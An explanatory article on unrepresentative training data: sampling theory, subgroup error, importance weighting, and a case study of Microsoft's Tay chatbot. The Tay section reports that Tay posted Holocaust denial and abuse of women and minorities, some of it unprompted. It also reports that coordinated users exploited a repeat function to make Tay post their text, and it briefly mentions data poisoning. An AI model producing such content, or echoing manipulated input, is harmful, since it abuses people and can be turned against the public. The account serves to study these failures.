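# Unrepresentative training data: Tay, women in historical occupational texts, and skewed face datasets

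## What it means for training data to be unrepresentative

Training data are unrepresentative when they differ, in ways that matter for the task, from the people, texts or situations on which the system will be used. To build a machine-learning system, a developer collects examples, such as labelled photographs, pages of text or records of past loans. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit those examples closely, and the developer then applies the model to new cases. Researchers and journalists often cite unrepresentative data as the reason why a chatbot insults people, a language system ties certain jobs to men, or a face system makes more mistakes with some faces than with others.

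Three cases recur in discussions of unrepresentative training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned partly from whoever chose to talk to it. A collection of historical texts includes women's work only where someone wrote about it and a library kept the text. Face datasets contain people whose photographs were easy to collect, and for years most of those people were men and most were lighter-skinned.

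### Population, frame, sample and error

Suppose a bank wants a program to predict which applicants will repay a loan. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses a version of this example to explain how developers build such systems. The target population is everyone the program is meant to work for, which here means all future applicants. The bank has no list of them, so it uses its records of past loans. Those records are the sampling frame, the source from which the bank draws data, and they contain no repayment history for anyone it turned away. The bank then trains the program on a sample from the frame, perhaps the last five years of loans with complete paperwork.

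Now suppose that 10,000 people apply: 9,000 with a salary, 900 self-employed and 100 seasonal farm workers. The program misjudges 4% of the salaried applicants, 10% of the self-employed and 50% of the farm workers. Its overall error rate is 5%, which may look respectable. A system's error rate for one group alone is called a subgroup error. The overall rate hides the 50% subgroup error for farm workers because there are so few of them.

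A large sample does not protect against a bad sampling frame. The standard illustration is a poll by the American magazine *Literary Digest* before the presidential election of 1936, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik retells in his textbook *Bit by Bit*. The magazine sent ballots to 10 million people, whose names came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, and got 2.4 million back, roughly a thousand times as many as a modern poll collects. The ballots pointed to a victory for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. People with telephones and cars were wealthier than the electorate and leaned towards Landon, and among those who received a ballot, Landon's supporters were more likely to return it. Because the magazine wrote to everybody in its frame, random sampling error played no part in the failure. Salganik concludes that haphazard data can still be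 useful, but that an analyst has to know how they were collected and correct for it, for instance by giving more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented.

### Four meanings of "representative"

In everyday speech a representative sample is simply a good one. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller went through non-scientific writing, scientific writing and then the literature of statistics itself in a series of papers that began in 1979, to find out what people meant by the phrase. Their first two papers identified six uses, which Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, apply to present-day datasets. By the end of the series there were nine, according to *Statistics and language*, all of them common. One of the uses is mere praise, with no reason given. Three others matter a good deal for training data,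 and machine-learning researchers have since added a fourth, equal numbers per group. A sample of 300 from the bank's 10,000 applicants would look quite different under each:

| Meaning | Salaried | Self-employed | Seasonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miniature of the population | 270 | 27 | 3 |
| Coverage of every group (one possibility) | 220 | 50 | 30 |
| Equal numbers per group | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Absence of selective forces (a lottery) | about 270 | about 27 | about 3, but none in roughly one draw in twenty |

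The miniature is the oldest of these ideas in survey work. According to *The First Controversy*, a Statistics Canada history, the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær defended it before the International Statistical Institute in 1895 under the name "representative method". But no sample can be a miniature in every respect. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that nobody can check every characteristic, let alone every combination, and that if a population contains a miniature, a perfect miniature of that population would have to contain one too. Somebody therefore has to decide which characteristics the sample should match.

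A sample has coverage if it includes the population's variety, even if the proportions don't match. A stricter version requires equal numbers from each group. Chasalow and Levy trace this version to the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji, who call such collections "user-representative sets". Building one may mean deliberately collecting more from small groups than their share of the population. The absence of selective forces is a property of the sampling procedure, not of the resulting sample. A fair lottery favours nobody, but any single draw can still be lopsided, as the last row of the table shows.

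Dataset builders mostly have coverage in mind. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two leading conferences in 2021 and noted which ideas each relied on. Coverage turned up in 93 of them and the miniature in 25. Another 48 invoked selective forces, usually to admit that some had been at work, and 12 asserted representativeness without justification. (A paper could count under several headings.)

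Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measured the effects of this choice using census records for 195,665 people in California. They trained simple models to predict income from age, sex, race, education, working hours and a few other facts. One model was trained on a miniature that matched the state's mix of age, sex and race, and another on a coverage sample of the same size, about 31,000 people, that favoured those with unusual combinations of characteristics. When tested on other Californians, the miniature model had the smaller average error, 0.79 against 0.83 on the study's scale. The coverage model's predictions depended less on whether a person was white or Native American, a group that makes up 0.9% of the state's records. The measure of this dependence was 0.16, against 0.24 for the miniature model, where zero means no dependence. Some of that dependence reflects real differences in income,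 so a lower figure need not mean better predictions, but a second measure that allows for actual income was also lower. The coverage model also performed better than the miniature model in 41 of 50 places outside California (49 states and Puerto Rico).

The experiment used one kind of model on tabular data, and the paper cautions against expecting the same results everywhere. Its coverage method finds minorities by looking for sparse regions of the data. If the numerical representations of images of people from different groups lie close together, the method can miss the people it is meant to include.

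For a trained system, a representative sample is best understood as one that matches the target population in the respects that matter for the task. The population and those respects have to be specified each time, and Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word "can rarely stand alone". Anyone who calls a dataset unrepresentative should say whom it fails to represent and in what respect.

### A skewed sample and a skewed world

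Imagine two collections of biographies, each covering 1,000 people in some occupation, 950 men and 50 women.

In the first occupation, women did hold 5% of the jobs, so the sample is accurate. A system that learns from it to expect a man has learned something true about that workforce. The inequality lies in who could train for the work and who got hired. This is historical bias, meaning inequality that even an accurate sample reproduces.

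In the second occupation women held 20% of the jobs, so an accurate sample would have contained 200 of them. Three quarters of those women are missing. Put differently, a woman in that occupation was only about a fifth as likely as a man to end up in the collection. This is selection bias, a mismatch between sample and target population that comes from how items got into the sample. (The true figure of 20% may reflect unequal opportunity too, in which case both biases are present.)

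A researcher cannot tell the two collections apart from their contents alone. Each has the same 50 women, and a model trained on either could learn the same association. Distinguishing them requires an outside count, such as a census, which may have gaps of its own. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) makes the general point that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population if the population's distribution is unknown.

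The remedies also differ. A better sampling frame would bring the share of women in the second occupation up towards 20%, while more careful sampling of the first would return 5% again. A developer could still rebalance the data for the first occupation, changing each group's share of the training set by collecting, removing or reweighting examples, but would then be choosing to depart from an accurate picture. Suresh and Guttag give a real example in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an earlier version of their framework. Women were 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies in 2018. Whether an image search for "CEO" should return 5% women depends on what the search is for, so a count of executives can't settle it. Google changed its results to include a higher proportion of women.

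The distinction is harder to draw when the population changes over time. Suppose the first collection dates from 1920 and women hold 20% of the same jobs today. The collection still represents 1920 accurately, but it represents the present badly, even though nobody was left out, because the target population has changed while the sampling frame still covers 1920. Suresh and Guttag make the same observation about data from Boston 30 years ago.

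Disputes over using old data to represent the present go back at least to the 1880s. Chasalow and Levy describe how American life insurers in that decade charged Black customers the same premiums as white customers for two thirds of the benefit, and justified this with mortality figures from sources such as the 1870 census. Opponents objected that mortality after slavery need not follow mortality under it, so the figures might not hold for the present or the future. They also argued that equal treatment was a matter of right, whatever the figures showed. The first objection disputes whether the sample fits its target, while the second would hold even if the fit were perfect. Historical bias raises the second kind of objection.

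### Where harm enters a system

Suresh and Guttag open with a hypothetical example of two developers who seem to have the same problem. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates, and it gives women lower ratings. He adds many more women to the training data, but the model doesn't improve, because its labels are ratings given by people, and the new ratings reflect the same prejudice as the old ones. The example shows how to test any claim that sampling causes a harm, by changing only the sample and checking whether the harm goes away.

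Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of harm, roughly in the order they arise as a system is built and used. Historical bias comes first because it exists before anyone collects data. Their example is the word embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word and that a program learns from the words appearing near it. Embeddings built from a given decade's texts reflect that decade's stereotypes about women and ethnic minorities.

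They call the next problem representation bias. It arises when a sample contains too little of some part of the population, and the model then does poorly on that part. Their example is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images meant for general use. About 45% of its images came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on it was markedly worse at recognising, for example, a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India.

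Selection bias is one kind of representation bias, but a sample can have representation bias without selection bias. If pregnant people are 5% of the adults a medical system serves, they will also be 5% of a sample that matches that population exactly, and the model may still have too few examples to serve them well. Much of the confusion in debates about "biased data" comes from missing this distinction. A critic may want more examples of a group, while a defender correctly replies that the proportions are right.

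Any of the other five sources can produce unequal results even from a representative training sample, and several can operate at once. Measurement bias comes from labels that are poor proxies for what they are meant to represent, such as arrests used to measure crime. Aggregation bias comes from fitting a single model to groups for whom the same input means different things. In posts by young people in Chicago, for example, lines that look like threats may be lyrics by a local rapper. Learning bias comes from technical choices in training. Shrinking a model to save memory, for instance, tends to reduce accuracy on rarer kinds of example. Evaluation bias arises when the test data are skewed, so the score doesn't reflect the model's weaknesses. Deployment bias arises when people use a system for something it was not built to do.

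Suresh and Guttag's list has no separate entry for data poisoning, which means deliberately placing material in a system's training data to change its behaviour. Their categories mostly concern choices made by the people who build, test and use a system. In Tay's case, some of the people who supplied the data may also have been trying to spoil it.

### Gender classification and face recognition

The evidence about faces concerns two different tasks. Gender classification means labelling a face image as male or female, without identifying the person. Face recognition means deciding whether two images show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner, or finding a person in a gallery of images, as when police search a file of mugshots. Recognition systems can miss a true match or make a false match, which means treating two different people as the same person. In a police search,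 a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion.

Writers on the subject often treat facial recognition and other facial analysis tasks as the same. The earlier version of Suresh and Guttag's paper discusses programs that detect gender and smiles under a heading about "commercial facial recognition algorithms"; the later version corrects the heading to "Commercial Facial Analysis Tools". How often a gender classifier mislabels darker-skinned women does not measure how often a recognition system confuses two of them with each other. The distinction matters for sampling because a training set that is adequate for one task may be inadequate for the other.

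## How sampling theory links a skewed sample to unequal error

The loan program described earlier misjudged half of the seasonal farm workers but only 4% of the salaried applicants. Sampling theory offers two explanations for such a gap, and both can hold even if every record in the training data is correct. The program may apply a single rule to groups that differ, in which case the rule fits the larger group better. Or the training data may include too few members of the smaller group for the program to learn their patterns reliably. These problems call for different remedies, as two small numerical examples show.

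### Compromise and scarcity

Suppose a model must output the same number for everyone, and the correct number is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. Group A supplies 80% of the training data and group B supplies 20%. Most training procedures minimise the average error over all examples, and a common measure of error is the squared difference between prediction and truth. If the model outputs c, its average squared error is 0.8 × c² + 0.2 × (1 − c)², which is smallest at c = 0.2. Group A then has a squared error of 0.04 and group B has 0.64, sixteen times as large. If the groups had equal shares of the data, the best output would be 0.5 and each group would have a squared error of 0.25.

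This gap can arise even from a well-drawn sample. If B really is 20% of the population, then 0.2 is the best single number for that population, with an average error of 0.16. A developer who balances the data is choosing to lower B's error, even though this raises A's error and increases the average to 0.25.

Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, give a more realistic example, in which a formula predicts college performance from the SAT, an American admissions test. The majority hires tutors, sits the test several times and reports only its best score, while the minority does none of this. The same score then means different things in the two groups, and a formula that ignores group membership will fit the majority because the majority contributes more to the average. (Suresh and Guttag would call this aggregation bias.) Hashimoto, Srivastava and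 colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, point out that people whom a system serves badly may stop using it, which can widen the gap further. If B's share of the data fell to 10% for that reason, the best single output would drop to 0.1 and B's error would rise to 0.81.

The model can instead estimate a separate number for each group by averaging that group's examples, so one number no longer has to fit both groups. Individual examples vary around the group's true value, so the average of n examples has an expected squared error equal to their variance divided by n. If the variance is 1 in both groups, 800 examples from A give an error of 0.00125 and 200 examples from B give 0.005. The error for B is four times as large only because the sample contains fewer examples from B.

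The table shows what happens to both models as the training set changes.

| Training examples | Compromise: error for A | Compromise: error for B | Scarcity: error for A | Scarcity: error for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 A, 200 B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.00125 | 0.005 |
| 500 A, 500 B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 800 A, 800 B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00125 | 0.00125 |
| 8,000 A, 2,000 B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.000125 | 0.0005 |

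Under compromise, only the proportions matter. Rebalancing lowers B's error and raises A's, while ten times as much data in the old proportions changes neither. Under scarcity, 600 new examples from B cut its error to a quarter without changing A's, and a bigger dataset helps both groups even if it stays lopsided. Copying B's 200 examples until they number 800 would work as well as new data under compromise, but it would not reduce B's error under scarcity because copies leave B's average unchanged.

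A more flexible model would remove the compromise, but a developer may not be free to use one. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, note that a common reading of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act rules out separate lending models for different groups. They analyse a planner who must use limited data to estimate a single linear model for two groups, so both problems arise at once. They find that chance variation in the sample can noticeably shift error from one group to the other while raising the planner's overall loss only slightly. Similarly, in the toy example, if B happens to make up 22% of a random sample instead of 20%, the average error over the population rises by 0.0004, while B's error falls by about 0.03 and A's rises by about 0.008.

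### How error falls as a group's data grow

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for the error of one group in a mixed training set. If m is the number of examples from that group and n the total number from all groups, the group's expected error is roughly

a/m^p + b/n^q + c

The first term shrinks as the group's own examples accumulate, and the second shrinks as the whole dataset grows. The floor, c, remains no matter how much data of this kind the developer collects. The exponents p and q set how quickly the error falls, and a, b and c can differ between groups.

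In the scarcity example, a and p are 1 and the other terms are zero. When group membership is irrelevant to the task, a is zero, and a group benefits as much from other people's data as from its own. Many tasks fall between these two cases. For example, pay might rise with experience at the same rate in two groups with different starting salaries. Records from both groups then help to estimate the rate, but only a group's own records help to estimate its starting salary.

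The formula implies that the best sample for the population as a whole need not match its proportions. If the groups differ only in size, small groups should get more than their population share, because an extra example reduces error most where examples are few. In the scarcity example, the split of 1,000 examples that minimises average error gives B a third of them, although B is a fifth of the population. The average error falls from 0.0020 to 0.0018.

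The formula has no room for compromise, since under it more data from another group can never do harm. Rolf and colleagues found a case where they did. Their collection of skin-lesion photographs came from several studies, and one of these, which contained only benign lesions, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images. Leaving that study out raised the model's score on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905. (On this scale 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of malignant above benign.)

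When Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, the speed of improvement varied widely. In a task with pictures of animals and vehicles, quadrupling a group's own images roughly halved the first term, and the total number of images hardly mattered. For skin images from patients aged 55 and over, quadrupling the group's images cut the term by only about a quarter. The fits were also too unstable to use for deciding how to divide a sample between groups. In one experiment, they drew a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres and used the formula to choose the split for a new collection of 40,000. Over ten random pilots, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%.

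Evidence from multilingual language models is mixed on how much groups in the training data affect one another. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024), based on more than 100 models and 23 languages, reports that the error on a language family depends on that family's own share of the text and not on which other families make up the rest. *ATLAS* (2025) finds that adding languages slightly worsens performance on each, because a model of fixed size has limited capacity, but that languages also help one another, so each needs slightly less text of its own. The results may be compatible, since much of this help could come from related languages in the same family.

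### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's error into bias, variance and noise. Bias, which here does not mean prejudice, is the distance between the model's typical prediction and the best prediction anyone could make from the same inputs. Variance measures how much the predictions would change if the developer drew a different training set. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make, because the inputs don't fully determine the outcome. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of the differences in their bias, variance and noise.

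Fitting two groups with one compromise model produces a difference in bias, which a model flexible enough to fit both groups would remedy. If the difference is in variance because one group has too few examples, the remedy is to collect more. Neither remedy works for a difference in noise. If the bank's forms record monthly salary and little else, they may contain almost nothing that predicts whether a farm worker with seasonal income will repay. Forms from another 10,000 farm workers would have the same defect, so the bank would have to start recording other information.

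Chen and colleagues tested this on American census records, using a model to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Increasing the number of training records from 1,000 to 10,000, with the same mix of men and women, shrank the gap between men's and women's false-negative rates by 40%. False negatives were people who earned more than $50,000 but whom the model placed below that line. According to the fitted curves, unlimited data of the same kind would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false-negative rates and about 8 points in false-positive rates. Estimated noise was higher for men, so some of the remaining difference probably comes from information missing from the census records.

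Their hospital data show that a group's size does not reliably predict its error rate. In predicting deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients from clinical notes, error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who were 3.4% of the total, and not for White patients, who were 71%. In a third task, predicting ratings from the text of book reviews, the squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The analysis suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might close this gap completely. Across the three tasks, Chen and colleagues thus found one gap that looks entirely due to scarce data, one that is partly due to it, and one that has no simple relation to group size.

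### Why a large sample does not cure selection

So far, the examples from each group have been typical of that group. Selection can also make them atypical. For instance, the bank's files include only the farm workers it agreed to lend to. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives the exact error that selection causes in an average.

Suppose an analyst wants the average of some quantity G over a whole population but has records for only a fraction f of it. Give every person a marker R, equal to 1 if the dataset includes that person and 0 if it doesn't. The sample average is the population average of R × G, divided by the average of R, which is f. Subtracting the true average of G leaves the covariance of R and G, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a marker that is 1 for a fraction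 f of people is √(f(1 − f)). So

error = correlation of R and G × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation of G

This is algebra and holds for any dataset whose recorded values are accurate. The correlation reflects selection, the middle factor reflects the amount of data, and the standard deviation reflects how much people in the population differ.

Suppose 10,000 people in a population of 1,000,000 answer a yes-or-no survey question. Half the population would answer yes, so the standard deviation is 0.5, and the correlation between answering yes and being in the survey is 0.005. The survey's error is the product of the correlation, the standard deviation, and the square root of the ratio of people left out to people included, which is √(0.99/0.01), or about 9.95. That gives 0.005 × 0.5 × 9.95, or about 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of n people has a typical error of 0.5/√n, which is also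 2.5 points when n is 400, so the 10,000 responses are about as accurate as 400 random ones.

A correlation as small as 0.005 can reflect an ordinary difference in who takes part. If a survey reaches 5,250 of the 500,000 people who would say yes and 4,750 of the 500,000 who would say no, people in the yes group were about 10% more likely to take part, and the survey's estimate is 52.5% yes when the true figure is 50%.

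If the organisers collect ten times as many responses by the same route, they get 52,500 people who say yes and 47,500 who say no, and the result is still 52.5%. The sample now covers a larger fraction of the population, but the correlation rises to about 0.017, which cancels the gain. Meng sums up the problem as "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". The usual margin of error, which assumes random sampling, shrinks from about 1 point to 0.3, so the analyst becomes more confident in the same wrong figure.

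Meng estimated the correlation in a large survey before the 2016 American presidential election. For reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump, it was about −0.005. With a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Meng could calculate this only because the true result was known after the election. As with the two collections of biographies, outside information is needed, since the correlation cannot be calculated from a sample in which everyone has the same marker, 1.

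Size does help once a dataset covers nearly everyone. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, points out that a 99% sample gives almost no error even if selection was somewhat biased, but that people wrongly assume the same of datasets that are merely big. Meng calculates that an administrative file covering 80% of a population is more accurate than a 1% survey with a 60% response rate unless the file's correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. At 50% coverage, the threshold is about 13 times.

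The identity applies directly to testing a trained system, because G can be any number attached to a person, including 1 if the system misjudges that person and 0 if it doesn't. A test set that overrepresents people whom the system handles well will therefore give too low an error rate, and collecting more test data in the same way won't correct it. It is harder to work out what a model will learn from a skewed training set, because the identity describes the error in an average and a model is more than an average.

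### Importance weighting and its limits

For haphazard data, Salganik advised giving more weight to underrepresented kinds of people. The machine-learning version is importance weighting, which goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Each training example's weight is the share of such cases in the target population divided by their share in the sample. If the target is half A and half B but the sample is 80% A, each A example gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each B example gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In the compromise example, these weights move the output from 0.2 to 0.5, the same output a balanced sample would give.

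The method assumes that the same inputs lead to the same outcomes in the sample and in the target population. For the bank, farm workers who got loans must resemble those with identical paperwork who were turned down. Weights cannot correct the sample if this assumption is false.

Even when the assumption holds, weighting doesn't always help. Shimodaira showed that with enough data, the ratio is the best weight if the model is too simple to represent the truth, but equal weights are best if the model can represent it. The two examples fit this result. Weights matter when a model has to compromise between groups, because they determine which group it fits more closely, but counting the same 200 people more heavily doesn't improve a model that fits each group separately.

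Weights also make estimates less stable, because a few examples dominate. By the usual approximation, the 1,000 weighted examples above carry as much information as 640 equally weighted ones. If the sample had contained only 10 members of B, each would need a weight of 50, and the whole dataset would carry as much information as about 40 equally weighted examples. With no members of B, the ratio requires dividing by zero, and there are no examples to weight. *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification* (2022) formally states the condition that every kind of case in the target must also occur in the training data. *Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (2022) adds that, in practice, kinds of case that are common in the target but very rare in the sample also cause trouble. For a group that is absent or nearly so, the developer has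 to collect data or assume that the group resembles another.

A partial remedy is to soften the weights by raising each ratio to a power between 0 and 1, an idea that *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) also credits to Shimodaira. With a power of one half, the result in the compromise example is one third, between 0.2 and 0.5. But *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that the best power depends on things the developer doesn't know, such as how severe the mismatch is and how badly the model fits.

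Weighting can also have little lasting effect on large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), trained standard networks with weights as extreme as 256 to 1. The weights mattered early on, but after enough training, most of the ratios they tried gave results indistinguishable from those of unweighted training. This is probably because weights affect which examples a model favors when it can't fit them all, and a sufficiently flexible network can fit every training example. Some techniques that keep a network from fitting its data too closely restored part of the effect. In the experiments by Rolf and colleagues, weighting helped most when one group was very scarce, though less than a better-chosen training set did, and it increased the error on the book reviews.

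### What theory leaves open about a particular system

These formulas show that a group's error can depend on its share of the data, but they don't include the values needed to calculate how strongly it does so in a given chatbot or face classifier. The obvious clues to the strength of the effect are poor guides.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took partly trained models and trained them further on eleven versions of a dataset, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points while keeping the total size the same. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not this further training included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training included none of them. The researchers then tested whether such differences arose because a group was scarce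 in the original training data, because the model did badly on it to begin with, or because its mix of positive and negative cases was lopsided. None of these three common explanations consistently predicted which groups would benefit from a larger share.

Alloula and colleagues' own explanation concerns how the model represents its inputs internally, as lists of numbers. If examples from two groups have the same correct label and nearly the same representations, what the model learns from one group carries over to the other. They proved that when the representations overlap almost completely, changing the mix of groups in the training data cannot change a group's accuracy by much more than it changes overall accuracy. In a demonstration with red and green digits, a model that sorted odd from even numbers needed training examples of both high and low digits, but not of both colours. In two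 large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by the type of X-ray view raised accuracy by two or three percentage points.

That measure can give a developer some warning before an expensive round of data collection, but it requires access to the model and a sample from each group. In most of the tests, the researchers adjusted existing models, and effects were up to ten times as steep when they adjusted the whole network or trained it from scratch. The result also depends on how the analyst defines the groups. The balance of white and non-white patients may not affect a model's performance even when the share of some smaller population within either category does.

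## Case reports of Tay and later chatbots

Tracing a chatbot's behaviour to its training data requires access to both the underlying system and the data, and Microsoft never released either for Tay. Public knowledge of Tay comes from the company's statements, journalists' reports and tweets that users copied before Microsoft deleted them. These sources agree on most of what happened in March 2016, but they give much weaker support to the popular explanation that Tay learned to be racist from racist users.

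### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft described Tay as an experiment in "conversational understanding" and aimed it at Americans aged 18 to 24. The idea came from XiaoIce, a popular chatbot the company already ran in China. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote that XiaoIce's success had made the team wonder whether a similar bot would captivate people in a very different culture. His account appears in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the apology Microsoft posted two days after Tay's launch. Tay told jokes, played games, shared horoscopes and commented on users' selfies in the slang of a young American woman.

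On launch day, Vanian's *Microsoft Unveils Sarcastic Millennial Chat Bot Powered By Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported that Microsoft had built Tay by "mining relevant public data" and adding material from an editorial staff that included improvisational comedians. The company said that it had anonymised the public data, but it gave no details of the AI methods. In its apology, Microsoft said that it had also done a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot. Tay had prepared replies on some sensitive subjects. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) gives the example of Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold.

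Tay began tweeting on the morning of 23 March 2016, and Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours later. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), or about 100 a minute. Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016) counts about 93,000 at the end of April, after Microsoft had deleted many of the most offensive ones. Some of Tay's tweets praised Hitler or denied the Holocaust. Others abused women and minorities, or insulted individuals such as the game designer Zoe Quinn, who was already a target of online harassment.

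Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. On 24 March it said that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns" and reflected the kinds of interactions people were having with it. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that a spokesperson the same day blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". In its apology of 25 March, Microsoft said that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. It accepted full responsibility for what it called a critical oversight, but did not identify the vulnerability or say that Tay had learned anything from the attackers. It said only that AI systems in general feed off both good and bad interactions with people.

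Tay briefly came back on 30 March. Fortune (2016) described it as stuck in a loop, talking to itself and several other accounts, and sending its more than 200,000 followers the same complaint about users' speed several times a second. Microsoft said it had accidentally put the bot online during testing. It never formally relaunched Tay, and in December 2016 it released a successor, Zo.

### Dictated and unprompted tweets

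Tay had a function that repeated a user's words on request. The Verge searched the tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had dictated. A screenshot that cut off the request could make those words look like Tay's own.

Tay posted other offensive tweets without any such request. When a user asked, in an otherwise unremarkable conversation, whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay's answer mentioned Hitler and totalitarianism. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up. Tay was also inconsistent. Within 15 hours it made both hostile and admiring statements about feminism, and its tweets about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, ranged from praise to insult. According to The Verge, nobody had dictated the tweets about Jenner.

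The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) gives the most detailed outside chronology. It traces the trolling to a thread opened at 11:00 on launch day on 4chan, a message board known for pranks and offensive material. For almost six hours, people there tried to provoke Tay more or less at random, and the blogger saw no sign that they had altered it. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on the repeat function, and within minutes someone posted about it on 4chan.

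The author's original post said that dictated text entered Tay's language system, where the bot could reuse and remix it. The author withdrew this claim in an update a few hours later, after searching and finding no evidence that Tay later reused any dictated text. The author accepted that nobody had dictated the tweet about Gervais, but thought it looked like a typical badly assembled sentence from a program drawing on a large body of text, which a bot could have produced without any contact with trolls.

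None of these accounts gives the number of offensive tweets among the 96,000, or how many of those were dictated. The public record is little more precise than The Verge's "many" and "some."

### What Microsoft never published about learning

Microsoft has not published how Tay learned from conversations, or how fast, and it isn't clear what kind of learning the company meant. Vanian reported that Tay would record its conversations with users to tailor its speech to specific people. Walker (2016), in the magazine *Reason*, quotes a developer who said on launch day that the more you talked to Tay, the better it could speak "to you". If Tay learned only in this personal way, a troll's messages would have changed only the replies that troll got.

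Outsiders gave their own descriptions of how Tay worked. The blog Ftrain stated that Tay copied pieces of users' messages into a database of stock phrases, rearranged them and later repeated them to other people. Neff and Nagy describe a system that stored typical conversations, searched them and ranked the possible answers. An anonymous commenter on Exploring Possibility Space, who claimed to have worked on an early version, insisted that Tay was a search engine and had nothing to do with AI. Storing and searching text could fit several of these descriptions, but they differ on the point that decides the dispute, which is whether one user's new messages could reach another user.

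A single offensive tweet could have arisen in at least four ways:

| Origin of the tweet | Does it require learning from other users? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A user dictated it | No | The message just before it |
| Tay responded to the wording of the current conversation, or to its record of that user | No | The full conversation, and the rules for using it |
| The material was in Tay at launch | No | The same question put to the launch version |
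| Tay picked it up from other people that day | Yes | Copies of Tay from before and after, with the messages in between |

Only the last row matches the popular story. For most of the well-known tweets that nobody dictated, the public evidence does not show whether that row or one of the two above it applies.

How quickly Tay learned from its users matters as much as how it learned from them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Tay started with 10 million lines of text and took in 100,000 more from users on its first day, of which 20,000 were abusive. Users' abuse would make up about 0.2% of the text Tay drew on if the bot weighted every line equally, but 20% if it drew only on that day's conversations. Users could therefore explain almost none of Tay's behaviour or much of it, depending on how the bot weighted new conversations, which only Microsoft knows.

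Exploring Possibility Space quotes a hobbyist developer whose chatbot started making racist remarks a day or two after activation. Using the logs, the developer traced the bot's hostility to Asians to one particularly vitriolic person. After several months of other conversations, the racism had become much rarer but had not gone away. This is only an anecdote from an online forum, but the developer could see which messages the bot had received before it produced offensive ones, and no comparable analysis of Tay is public.

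### An unrepresentative sample of speakers

If Tay did learn from its users in general, selection bias would be an obvious possible explanation for its behavior. The target population was Americans aged 18 to 24, but the sampling frame was anyone who chose to message the bot on Twitter or the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. A thread on 4chan would have brought in people who enjoy provoking others, and some of them probably wrote far more messages than an ordinary user. Meng's identity implies that collecting more conversations the same way would not have corrected the mismatch.

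The evidence is stronger for the first half of this argument than for the second. Hostile users clearly sought Tay out. But no one has published how many people talked to it, how old they were, or what share of their messages was abusive, so nobody can say how far the sample departed from the target. Tay's inconsistent tweets about feminism would fit a bot that had absorbed a mixture of speakers just as well as one built on a mixture of public data.

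Unrepresentative sampling isn't needed to explain dictated tweets, because one person can dictate a slogan to a bot however politely everyone else talks to it. The mix of users affects how many people will try, but a perfectly representative group of young adults would still include a few.

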